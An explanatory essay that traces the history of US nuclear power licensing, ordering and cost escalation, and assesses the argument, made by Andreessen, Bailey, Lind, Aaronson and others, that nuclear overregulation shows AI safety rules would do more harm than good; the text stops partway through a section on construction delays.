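# The comparison with overregulated nuclear power in arguments against AI safety regulation

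## How nuclear power grew and stalled in the United States

The United States has 94 working nuclear reactors, which supplied 17 percent of its electricity in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's page *U.S. nuclear industry*. Utilities ordered all but two of those reactors before 1979. The nuclear argument is that safety regulation did great harm by stalling the industry, and that safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would repeat the mistake. One version, in The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025), cites the two federal agencies that have regulated reactors as a warning against putting all AI under a single body. The stall is easy to document, but people who accept the same figures still disagree about its cause.

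### How a reactor works and when the money goes out

In a nuclear power reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat, which turns water into steam. The steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. A coal plant works in much the same way apart from the source of its heat, though the economics differ. Uranium costs little for the power it yields, but a reactor's owner must pay for the reactor vessel, the backup cooling systems, a massive containment building and years of engineering and labour before selling any electricity.

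Analysts separate a plant's overnight cost from its interest during construction. The overnight cost is what the plant would cost if a builder could put it up at once, with no interest to pay. Interest during construction is the financing cost that builds up before the plant earns anything, and it depends heavily on how long construction takes. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, the utility spends the money evenly, and lenders charge 8 percent a year. The interest comes to about $1.1 billion if construction takes five years and about $2.5 billion if it takes ten. A delay can therefore make the same plant much more expensive, and a comparison of overnight costs alone would not show the increase.

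Reactor engineers worry most about a meltdown. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling water escapes, say through a broken pipe, and the emergency cooling also fails, this heat can melt the core. The molten fuel may then melt through the steel vessel around it and, in the worst case, breach the containment building and release radioactivity.

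Experts trusted the containment buildings of small early reactors to hold even in a core meltdown. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians on the current regulator's staff, recounts how experts lost that confidence as reactors grew. Larger cores gave off more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings to match. In 1967 an expert group told the government that a core meltdown could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, protecting the public meant preventing a meltdown, which depended on cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

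### One agency to promote and to regulate

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. Walker and Wellock attribute this more to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first than to any shortage of energy. Under the Act, the AEC was responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial reactors, and protecting the public from the reactors' hazards.

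People worried that regulation would stifle the nuclear power industry before the industry existed. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". His colleagues largely agreed and wrote their first rules with that danger in mind.

The 1954 Act also set up licensing in two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant before the design was finished if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. The agency's engineers and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the application. From 1957 the law also required a public hearing. The utility then built the plant, submitted the final design, and applied for an operating licence, which it needed before it could load fuel.

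The arrangement was appealing for a young technology because construction could start while researchers were still working on the open safety questions. The AEC could then require changes along the way. A change that the regulator requires in a plant already approved, under construction or running is called a backfit. The utility carried the risk, since it might spend nearly the whole cost of a plant before it knew whether the plant could operate and in what form.

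At first, the AEC used its discretion in the industry's favor. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners still voted three to one to approve the permit, which they labeled "conditional".

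### The ordering boom

Utilities were slow to take up the offer. Nuclear plants cost more than coal plants, and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on Commonwealth Edison's Dresden station unless the government helped with liability. Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage. Even so, utilities and government agencies ordered only 29 reactors between 1953 and 1965.

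General Electric also did the most to break the deadlock. In 1963 it offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million. Under this turnkey contract, General Electric would deliver a finished plant and bear any cost overrun. It expected to lose money on the deal. Westinghouse, its main rival, followed with similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Meanwhile, utilities could buy nuclear plants at prices that beat coal. Concern about air pollution from coal also helped nuclear sales, as did new arrangements for sharing power between utilities, which made very large plants easier to justify.

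In 1966 and 1967 orders came in so fast that one utility veteran spoke of a "great bandwagon market". Nuclear plants made up 49 percent of the generating capacity that utilities bought in 1967. Manufacturers were soon selling units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although they had operating experience only with units of up to about 200 megawatts. A second, larger wave of orders followed. American buyers placed half of all their reactor orders up to 2003 between 1971 and 1974, with a peak of 42 orders in 1973. The country had 42 operable reactors at the time, so buyers were committing to big plants before there was much evidence of how they would perform.

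Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. The average review of a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities complained, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The delay came partly from the larger caseload and partly from new safety questions about large reactors. Walker and Wellock do not estimate how much each contributed.

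Emergency cooling was the most awkward of those questions. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a small, electrically heated model core through a break and then injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was 9 inches long, against 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the test did not prove that the real systems would fail. But it contradicted the predictions, and the AEC made matters worse by trying to keep the results quiet. Hearings on emergency cooling ran for 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

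In July 1971 a federal appeals court added to the AEC's work by ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the agency had taken far too narrow a view of its duty to weigh environmental effects. Critics also increasingly asked how one agency could both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over only its regulatory role. President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly because he hoped it would speed up licensing.

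### Orders stop and cancellations mount

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the official count of what happened next. A full-power operating licence is the closest indicator of a completed plant in these data.

| Period | Units ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Operable units at end of period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
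| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 21 | 14 | 13 |
| 1966–1974 | 217 | 16 | 108 | 50 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 2 | 51 | 104 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 177 | 132 | |

Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and the last two came in 1978. The collapse began four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It coincided with the NRC's first year, but the change of agency cannot explain much by itself, because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory functions and many of its unfinished disputes.

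Buyers eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 units, or 48 percent. Construction permits were issued for 177 units. The 82 units that never received one were all cancelled, as were 42 that did. These counts don't show whether regulation caused the cancellations, because a utility with a permit might still give up over delays or backfits, and one without a permit might withdraw because it no longer needed the power. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a short essay by the pseudonymous transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), names overregulation, cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand as the main possible causes, but says they are hard to rank.

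Construction continued long after ordering stopped. Another 51 reactors received full-power licences between 1980 and 1996, and the number of operable units peaked at 112 in 1990. Nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 19 percent in 1990. Output kept growing after 1990 even though there were fewer reactors, because operators ran them closer to capacity. The average plant produced 66 percent of its theoretical maximum in 1990 and 88 percent in 2003. Still, the stall in new building left nuclear power far short of early hopes. In 1962 the AEC predicted that nuclear plants might make up as much as half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. In that year they produced about 20 percent of its electricity.

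### A small revival

In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created an alternative to two-step licensing. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a combined licence gives a company both permission to build a plant and conditional permission to operate it. The licence specifies the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. A company can also use a standard design that the NRC has already certified, so that most design questions are already settled.

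Nobody applied for years. Then, between 2007 and 2009, the NRC received 18 applications, some for more than one reactor, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. It had granted none by the end of 2011. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued 14 combined licences. According to the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*, holders later gave up six of these, and only two led to working reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. These opened in 2023 and 2024. One other reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, received an operating licence in 2015, but its construction had begun during the first boom and then stopped for many years. No reactor ordered after 1978 entered service until Vogtle 3 opened 45 years later.

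The average American reactor is now about 44 years old, but new projects have started to move forward. In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor (*NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years for High-Temperature Gas-Cooled*, 2026). A month earlier the Commerce Department had outlined a $120 billion agreement for eight large reactors (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). As the 14 combined licences show, permits and framework agreements do not always lead to finished plants.

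### The two radiation principles that critics blame

Critics of nuclear regulation often focus on the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and the rule based on it. The model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level, so a very small dose to millions of people can yield the same expected number of cancers as a large dose to a few. High doses cause cancer, but Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem (thousandths of a rem, a unit of radiation dose) it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else is responsible.

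The ALARA rule requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". They must stay under the legal dose limits and keep reducing doses below them. If the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is right, every reduction prevents some expected harm, so the only limit on how far operators must go is what counts as "reasonably" achievable.

The thinking behind both is older than commercial nuclear power. In 1946 the main American committee of radiation experts replaced the term "tolerance dose", which had suggested that small exposures were harmless, with "maximum permissible dose". By the 1960s the AEC allowed a member of the public 0.5 rem a year from a nuclear plant, and most plants released only a few percent of what the rules permitted. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a government-funded laboratory, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cancers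 a year if everyone in the country received the permissible population dose. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. The AEC replied that they had extrapolated from high doses and that the whole population could not possibly receive the dose at a plant's fence. Most radiation experts sided with the AEC. The agency nonetheless proposed design targets in 1971 that cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public, over the protests of industry and many radiation specialists.

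The United States may soon abandon ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC had proposed to replace ALARA with a graded system, in which precautions become stricter as workers' potential doses approach the limits. The dose limits would not change. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

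## The argument from nuclear power to AI, and who makes it

People usually make the nuclear argument in a sentence or two, often on the way to some other point. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear building stalled.
2. Safety regulation was the main cause of the stall.
3. That regulation did more harm than it prevented.
4. AI and its safety rules are like nuclear power and its safety rules in the respects that matter.

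The conclusion is that safety rules for AI would also do more harm than they prevent, so governments should not adopt them. Most writers assert premises 2 and 3 and leave premise 4 unstated.

### What would make each premise true

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish, because reactor orders collapsed after 1974. It concerns new construction, not output, which kept growing.

Premise 2 is true if utilities would have kept ordering and finishing reactors at something like the old rate under lighter safety rules, with everything else unchanged. Evidence that the rules raised costs supports the premise but doesn't settle it, because utilities might have stopped ordering anyway. Anyone defending the premise also has to say what counts as safety regulation. The essayist transhumanist_atom_understander suggests that local interference with construction may have mattered more than federal radiation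 standards, and gives the example of a Long Island plant that its owner completed but never started because of local opposition. Some people would call such interference regulation too, but it isn't clear that a more lenient NRC would have saved the plant.

Premise 3 says that nuclear power suffered from overregulation, meaning rules whose added cost exceeds the value of the harm they prevent. A little notation helps here. Let *H* be the total harm from the stall, mainly air pollution and greenhouse gases from the fossil-fuel plants that ran in place of reactors. Let *s* be the share of the stall that regulation caused, *C* the cost of compliance at the plants that utilities did build, and *B* the harm that regulation prevented. Premise 3 is then true if

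*s* × *H* + *C* > *B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100, *C* is 10 and *B* is 50. If regulation caused 80 percent of the stall, the left side is 90 and the rules did more harm than good. If it caused 30 percent, the left side is 40 and the rules were worth having. So premise 3 depends partly on how much of the stall regulation caused, and a critic cannot attribute every death from coal smoke to regulation. *B* is also hard to estimate, because it consists largely of accidents that never happened.

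The inequality applies to the rules as a whole, which might have been worth their cost even if the last and most expensive ones were not. Showing that one radiation rule was wasteful is therefore not enough to establish premise 3.

Premise 4 requires AI to resemble nuclear power only in the ways that made the nuclear rules harmful. If the rules did harm by adding years of interest to a huge upfront investment, AI rules are comparable only if they would delay something similarly expensive. If they did harm because people exaggerated the danger, someone has to show that people are exaggerating the danger of AI too. The size of the worst accident matters under either explanation. If the worst AI accident would be far worse than the worst reactor accident, *B* could be far larger for AI, and the inequality could fail for AI even if it held for nuclear power.

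The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who is certain of premise 1, and who thinks each of the other three is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 51 percent. AI safety rules might still be a bad idea for reasons unrelated to nuclear power.

There is also a weaker conclusion, that safety rules can do more harm than good and that legislators should consider what they would be giving up. This needs much less support, because it requires only that some nuclear rules did more harm than good and that AI rules could go wrong in a similar way. Writers on the subject often move between the two conclusions without saying so.

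### Andreessen against the precautionary principle

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he condemns the precautionary principle as "deeply immoral". The principle is a family of rules that allow or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Andreessen writes that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

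In a different part of the manifesto, he writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and describes deaths that AI would have prevented as "a form of murder". He doesn't explicitly connect this passage with the one on nuclear power, but someone who wants to slow AI down because of harm it has not yet done relies on the kind of reasoning that he blames for the loss of nuclear power. He also puts "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety" on the same list of bad ideas as the precautionary principle.

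Taken literally, Andreessen's objection applies to most proposed rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because those rules aim at harms that nobody has yet observed. It applies to a cheap rule of that kind, such as a duty to report test results, as much as to an expensive one. It doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI has already caused.

Andreessen gives no evidence for his account of where the precautionary principle came from, and ends with a list of recommended thinkers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Early American reactor policy was close to the opposite of precaution, since the Atomic Energy Commission let construction begin while important safety questions were still open. The later radiation rules fit his description better.

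Andreessen also writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Even if utilities had finished all 259 reactors they ordered, the country would have had only about a quarter of that number. The gap between 1,000 plants and the number that exist is therefore a poor measure of what regulation prevented.

A more basic problem with the passage on AI is that Andreessen counts the people who would die because AI came later, but not anyone who might die because it came too soon. In the notation above, he treats *B* as zero. That may be his considered view, but it is what he and the advocates of safety rules disagree about.

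### Bailey and Lind against an agency

Two other writers criticize a type of institution. The first was replying to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when many in the industry were asking for regulation. Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, especially those with capabilities that could pose significant risks (Fortune, 2025). When a senator suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model, Altman agreed that the "NRC is a great analogy". GeekWire reported that he also agreed that powerful new AI systems should get as much regulatory scrutiny as nuclear reactors.

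Ronald Bailey responded the same day in Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the NRC "has basically regulated the nuclear power industry to near death", causing additional deaths from pollution and accidents and additional greenhouse gas emissions. He also blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the AI researcher Gary Marcus had offered the senators as a model, for the 12 to 15 years a new drug takes to reach patients. Bailey expected a similar agency for AI to deny people much of the technology's benefit "while providing precious little extra safety".

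Nuclear power is one of Bailey's two examples of what happens when a company needs an agency's approval before it can sell anything. He doesn't object to all law, and he wrote approvingly of another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, who pointed out that companies using AI are already liable for the harm they do. An employer that discriminates in hiring breaks the law whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, and a patient who gets bad medical advice from an AI system could sue the company that built it.

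Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurance was not enough for reactor builders. This suggests a limit to this alternative, since ordinary liability works less well when the worst accident could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Bailey might reply that AI poses no such risk, but that would weaken the comparison with reactors. His article is also too short to include evidence that the NRC, rather than something else, did the damage.

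When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune called this testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier.

In his 2025 essay for The Spectator, Michael Lind objects to an agency that covers too much. He asks readers to imagine that a government in 1900 had set up a Department of Electricity and told it to write a single code for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring. The job would have been impossible. Governments instead put rules about wiring into building codes and rules about toasters into product safety law. Lind thinks they should handle AI sector by sector too. He sees the AEC as a real-life Department of Electricity, because it was in charge of weapons, research and power plants at once.

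Lind is fairly cautious about premise 2. He reports that "many energy analysts" blame the centralisation of authority in the AEC and NRC for the slowdown in licensing, and describes how accidents, the counterculture and fear of nuclear war turned the public against reactors. His parallel fits the AEC better than its successor, the NRC, which had a much narrower job, and reactor orders didn't recover under the NRC. A regulator that dealt only with frontier AI models would also have little in common with a department responsible for every toaster. Lind has a good argument against one code for all uses of AI, but it is weaker against special rules for a handful of very capable models.

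Lind also rejects the opposite extreme. He describes the American treatment of the early internet as "too light a regulatory touch", and his main example is a 1998 law that barred states and cities from imposing certain taxes on online commerce. He argues that large online retailers would almost certainly have done well without it, so the law may just have enriched their shareholders. He opposes special exemptions of this kind for AI companies. He also sees no case for a moratorium on AI development unless one believes in "apocalyptic fears" that he thinks "owe more to science fiction than to science". His case therefore depends on a judgment about the size of the risk, which can't be drawn from the history of the AEC. He kept to the same general position in the 2026 dispute over an AI regulator, arguing in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) for relying chiefly on existing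 laws, with modifications.

### Aaronson against certainty

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the argument in *Should GPT exist?* He was working at OpenAI on ways to make AI-written text detectable, and people kept writing to tell him that the company was endangering humanity. He replied with an example he said he thought about constantly. Activists of the 1970s and 1980s "felt absolutely sure that they were doing the right thing" in fighting nuclear power, a certainty he calls "as misplaced as it's possible to be". They held that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough, so they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost. Aaronson argues that this forced the world to burn more fossil fuels and helped bring about the present climate crisis.

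Aaronson accepts premises 1 to 3 without much argument but draws an unusually modest conclusion from them. He adds, only half seriously, that if global warming turns out to be all that prevents another ice age, the activists will have saved civilisation after all. He concludes that people are bad at predicting the long-run effects of a technology, so he declines to endorse anybody's detailed scenario for AI, utopian or disastrous. That should trouble confident accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions, about as much as confident pessimists.

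Aaronson also says how much risk he would take. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. By that standard, anyone who puts the risk from AI well above 2 percent should turn the bargain down. One reader commented that no reasonable estimate could be lower than 2 percent and suggested 30 percent as a floor. Aaronson concedes in the post that if you think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "then nothing else is relevant". He aims his example at people who are confident about smaller or vaguer dangers. It doesn't settle how large the danger from AI is, and the blogger Scott Alexander later disagreed with him on that point.

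Another reader pointed out that many people in the 1970s believed oil and gas would soon run out, and that if the activists believed it too, they could not have foreseen that opposing reactors would mean decades more of fossil fuels. A rule can be reasonable when legislators adopt it and still do more harm than good. Premise 3 is about how things turned out, but advice to present-day legislators has to be about how to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

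### Did the NRC ban new plants?

From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay for supporters of faster technological progress, is much less forgiving than Aaronson's post. Its author blames "nuclear Doomers" for the creation of the NRC, which the essay says "has unilaterally banned new nuclear power plants for 50 years". The author compares these Doomers with the "dangerous fringe" that now wants to slow or stop AI research, and warns that such a slowdown would cause a stagnation that kills hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. A reader objected that the supposed fringe includes some of the pioneers of AI.

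That is false, because the NRC granted permits and licences in those years. The claim about the agency's origin is also too simple, since it leaves out that President Nixon hoped for faster licensing.

Later the essay calls the NRC a "de-facto ban", which is more defensible. It could mean that the NRC gave permission but attached so many conditions that building no longer made financial sense. The long wait for Vogtle 3 is at least consistent with that. But this is premise 2 in stronger language, and it needs evidence about what the conditions cost. Most of the combined licences of the 2010s led to no reactor, and transhumanist_atom_understander notes that the two reactors companies did finish had heavy support from government loans. The other projects had permission too, so the cost of meeting the rules may have been one obstacle, along with everything else that makes a reactor expensive.

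### Official uses, and the opposite lesson

The White House has used the example too. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told technologists in Texas that "stagnation was a choice" (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*). He said that the regulatory regime of the 1970s had become "an ever-tightening ratchet" and called regulation "the greatest obstacle to limitless energy in this country". By his count, the country had 30 working nuclear plants at the end of 1972, with 55 under construction and more than 80 ordered or planned. In the last 30 years, he said, it had built three reactors and closed ten. (He seems to have meant Watts Bar 2 and Vogtle 3 and 4. Counting one licensed in 1996 would make four.)

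These figures document premise 1, and Kratsios asserts premise 2. He then draws a lesson for new technology in general, including AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, but he doesn't discuss AI safety rules. He asks for a review of existing rules to find out "whom they really protect and what they really cost", and some safety rules might well survive such a review.

Kratsios lists nuclear power alongside the end of the moon landings, the retirement of the supersonic airliner Concorde and the slowness of American trains. Reactor safety rules can't explain why a government space programme stopped going to the moon. If all these slowdowns happened at about the same time, they may share a cause, which Kratsios thinks was regulation generally. But the list could also be evidence of a broader cause than regulation, in which case nuclear regulation would deserve less of the blame.

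In May 2025 President Trump issued executive orders calling for nuclear power to quadruple by 2050. The Spectator quotes the administration's complaint that the NRC had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks". Premises 2 and 3 had in effect become government policy, although the complaint was about reactors, not AI.

Meanwhile, people who want stricter AI rules have cited nuclear power as a model. In October 2026, Jackson Chen reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former OpenAI safety lead wanted releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj argued that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry.

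These writers and the critics of the NRC can agree on many of the facts. A full assessment of nuclear regulation would include the running plants and the accidents they haven't had, which its admirers focus on, as well as the plants that were never built, which its critics focus on.

### Reactors and bombs

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons rather than electricity. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have become the dominant one. In 2024 an official commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project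 2".

The comparison with nuclear weapons is mostly about races between countries, the concentration of power and the possibility of mass death. The policies people derive from it include treaties, inspections and controls on key materials. It doesn't depend on why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, so either comparison could be right without the other. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, told The Hugh Hewitt Show that the weapons analogy was "highly overstretched", first of all because AI is a consumer technology. Someone could agree with him and still make the argument from nuclear power. Aaronson uses both comparisons in one post. He cites nuclear weapons as an awe-inspiring technology that the world heavily restricts because they kill millions of people, and nuclear power as a technology that people wrongly held back.

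The NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are easy to confuse as models for AI regulation, partly because Altman invoked both at the same hearing in 2023. He accepted the NRC as an analogy and also named the IAEA as a precedent, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The NRC licenses American reactors. The IAEA is an international body, founded in 1957 to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. Even if the NRC stifled an industry, that is little evidence about whether an international inspectorate for AI would work. Röhrlich has her own doubts about simple nuclear analogies. She points out, for example, that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons came from disagreements about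 where it lay. She is responding to the argument that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and AI has none.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

Academic work on AI governance also draws more on nuclear weapons than on nuclear power. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorts them by the problem they address. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible but governments had not decided how to control it. Others cover military strategy and rivalry, or international agreements and agencies. A newer group covers safety regulation within a country, and it is mainly these works that discuss nuclear power plants.

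The scholars in that last group treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. One proposal is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below a preset threshold, so the regulator doesn't have to prove danger. Several want a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Other proposals borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it owes and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

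This literature contains little about the stall and seems to neglect the harm that safety rules do, whereas Andreessen leaves out the harm they prevent. Hatz does discuss cautionary lessons, but her examples are of other failures: the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy; Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project; and the IAEA's difficulty in enforcing its rules. Her summary of the work on domestic regulation contains no estimate of what nuclear safety rules cost.

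Still, the gap is not good evidence that scholars have examined the nuclear argument and rejected it. Hatz's listed search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation", which tend to find work on weapons. She also left out anything without explicit recommendations for AI. She looked for journal articles, preprints and policy reports, but the nuclear argument mostly appears in manifestos, magazine articles and speeches.

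Hatz's central finding bears on premise 4. She argues that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology don't require the two to be alike, though critics often dismiss the comparison because they are so different. Nuclear history can provide concepts for describing a problem, show what might go wrong, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences can also be instructive, for example when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would clearly fail for AI.

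This helps the weaker form of the nuclear argument more than the stronger one. The weaker form is a warning to consider the downsides of safety rules, which can be useful even if AI and reactors have little in common. The stronger form applies a verdict on nuclear regulation to AI, but that verdict depends on how large the harms are on each side. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and transferring a verdict against a policy seems to require it just as much. She also reports a worry among the scholars she reviewed that nuclear history is a single case that can't be rerun under different rules.

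## How safety regulation made reactors more expensive

Reactors that American utilities began building in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, while those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100. These figures are from the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a statistical study of 75 reactors. Both include financing and are in 1982 dollars, so general inflation can't explain the gap. About three quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, which excludes financing, so the later reactors needed far more labour, material and equipment per kilowatt.

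| Construction began | Reactors | Overnight cost per kW, first estimate | Overnight cost per kW, actual | Months to build, first estimate | Months to build, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
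| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Utilities foresaw little of this. For the reactors begun in 1974 and 1975, their first estimates were about a quarter of the actual overnight cost. On average their estimates were still too low when the plants were 90 percent complete. (Eight of the reactors in the last two rows were unfinished, so the agency used the latest estimates for those.)

Anyone defending premise 2 has to show that safety rules caused much of this increase, and that the increase stopped utilities from building. Decent evidence supports the second claim. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984) told Congress in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* that rising cost was the biggest reason utilities cancelled more nuclear plants than coal plants. In constant dollars, nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed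 in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. The first claim is harder to establish, because safety rules could raise costs in several ways, and most of them also involved the people running the projects.

### More material and more inspection

The AEC and later the NRC issued guides to acceptable ways of designing and building a plant. The number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. Over roughly the same period, plants came to need more of almost everything. A typical plant design of 1971 used about 2,000 feet of electric cable per megawatt, while eight plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 averaged about 5,000. New earthquake requirements also made parts more elaborate. Builders had held pipes in place with simple metal supports that cost a few hundred dollars each, but now had to use shock-absorbing supports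 that cost many thousands.

Quality control could raise the price of a part without changing the part itself. Until 1975, nuclear builders could use the same structural steel supports as other builders. After that, they had to buy supports that cost two to three times as much, though the steel was of the same quality. Quality-control procedures accounted for virtually all of the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment gave this only as an example because nobody had comprehensively studied the cost of quality control.

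Labour increased much more than material did. A plant started in 1967 needed about 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt, while 16 plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 averaged 21.6 hours. Labour therefore grew sixfold while the amount of cable grew two and a half times, so crews were installing more equipment and also spending longer on each piece.

### Changes during construction

A new safety rule adds the most cost when it is introduced after part of the plant has been built. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, called the effect of such changes "regulatory turbulence" and distinguished it from the cost of strict rules themselves. Designers who know from the start that a room must hold an extra pump can draw a bigger room, but if the rule is introduced once the walls are up, the builder may have to move installed pipes and cables or chip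 out concrete.

Two-step licensing made such changes likely because the AEC let construction begin before the design was finished. A slower project would also face more new rules, each of which could delay it further. This may help explain why larger reactors failed to deliver the savings that utilities expected. The Energy Information Administration estimated that a reactor 25 percent larger would cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. In practice it took 18 percent longer, and the extra time was associated with a 22 percent increase in cost. Phung (1987), in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, noticed that engineers working from designs predicted large savings from size, while economists studying finished plants found hardly any. Phung thought the findings differed because the engineers had left out regulatory costs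 and costs that grew with time.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to another round of requirements. AEI cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later. Their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. Because overnight cost excludes interest, AEI infers that the extra cost reflects physical rework and redesign. This goes a little too far, since slow work and poor planning also raise overnight cost, and many of the later reactors were already under stricter rules when construction began.

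### Idle workers and repeated work

One late change can hold up several crews on a construction site. According to the Energy Information Administration, the owner of a delayed plant might lay workers off and pay to hire replacements later, or keep them on with nothing to do. Morale suffered when crews had to tear out finished work.

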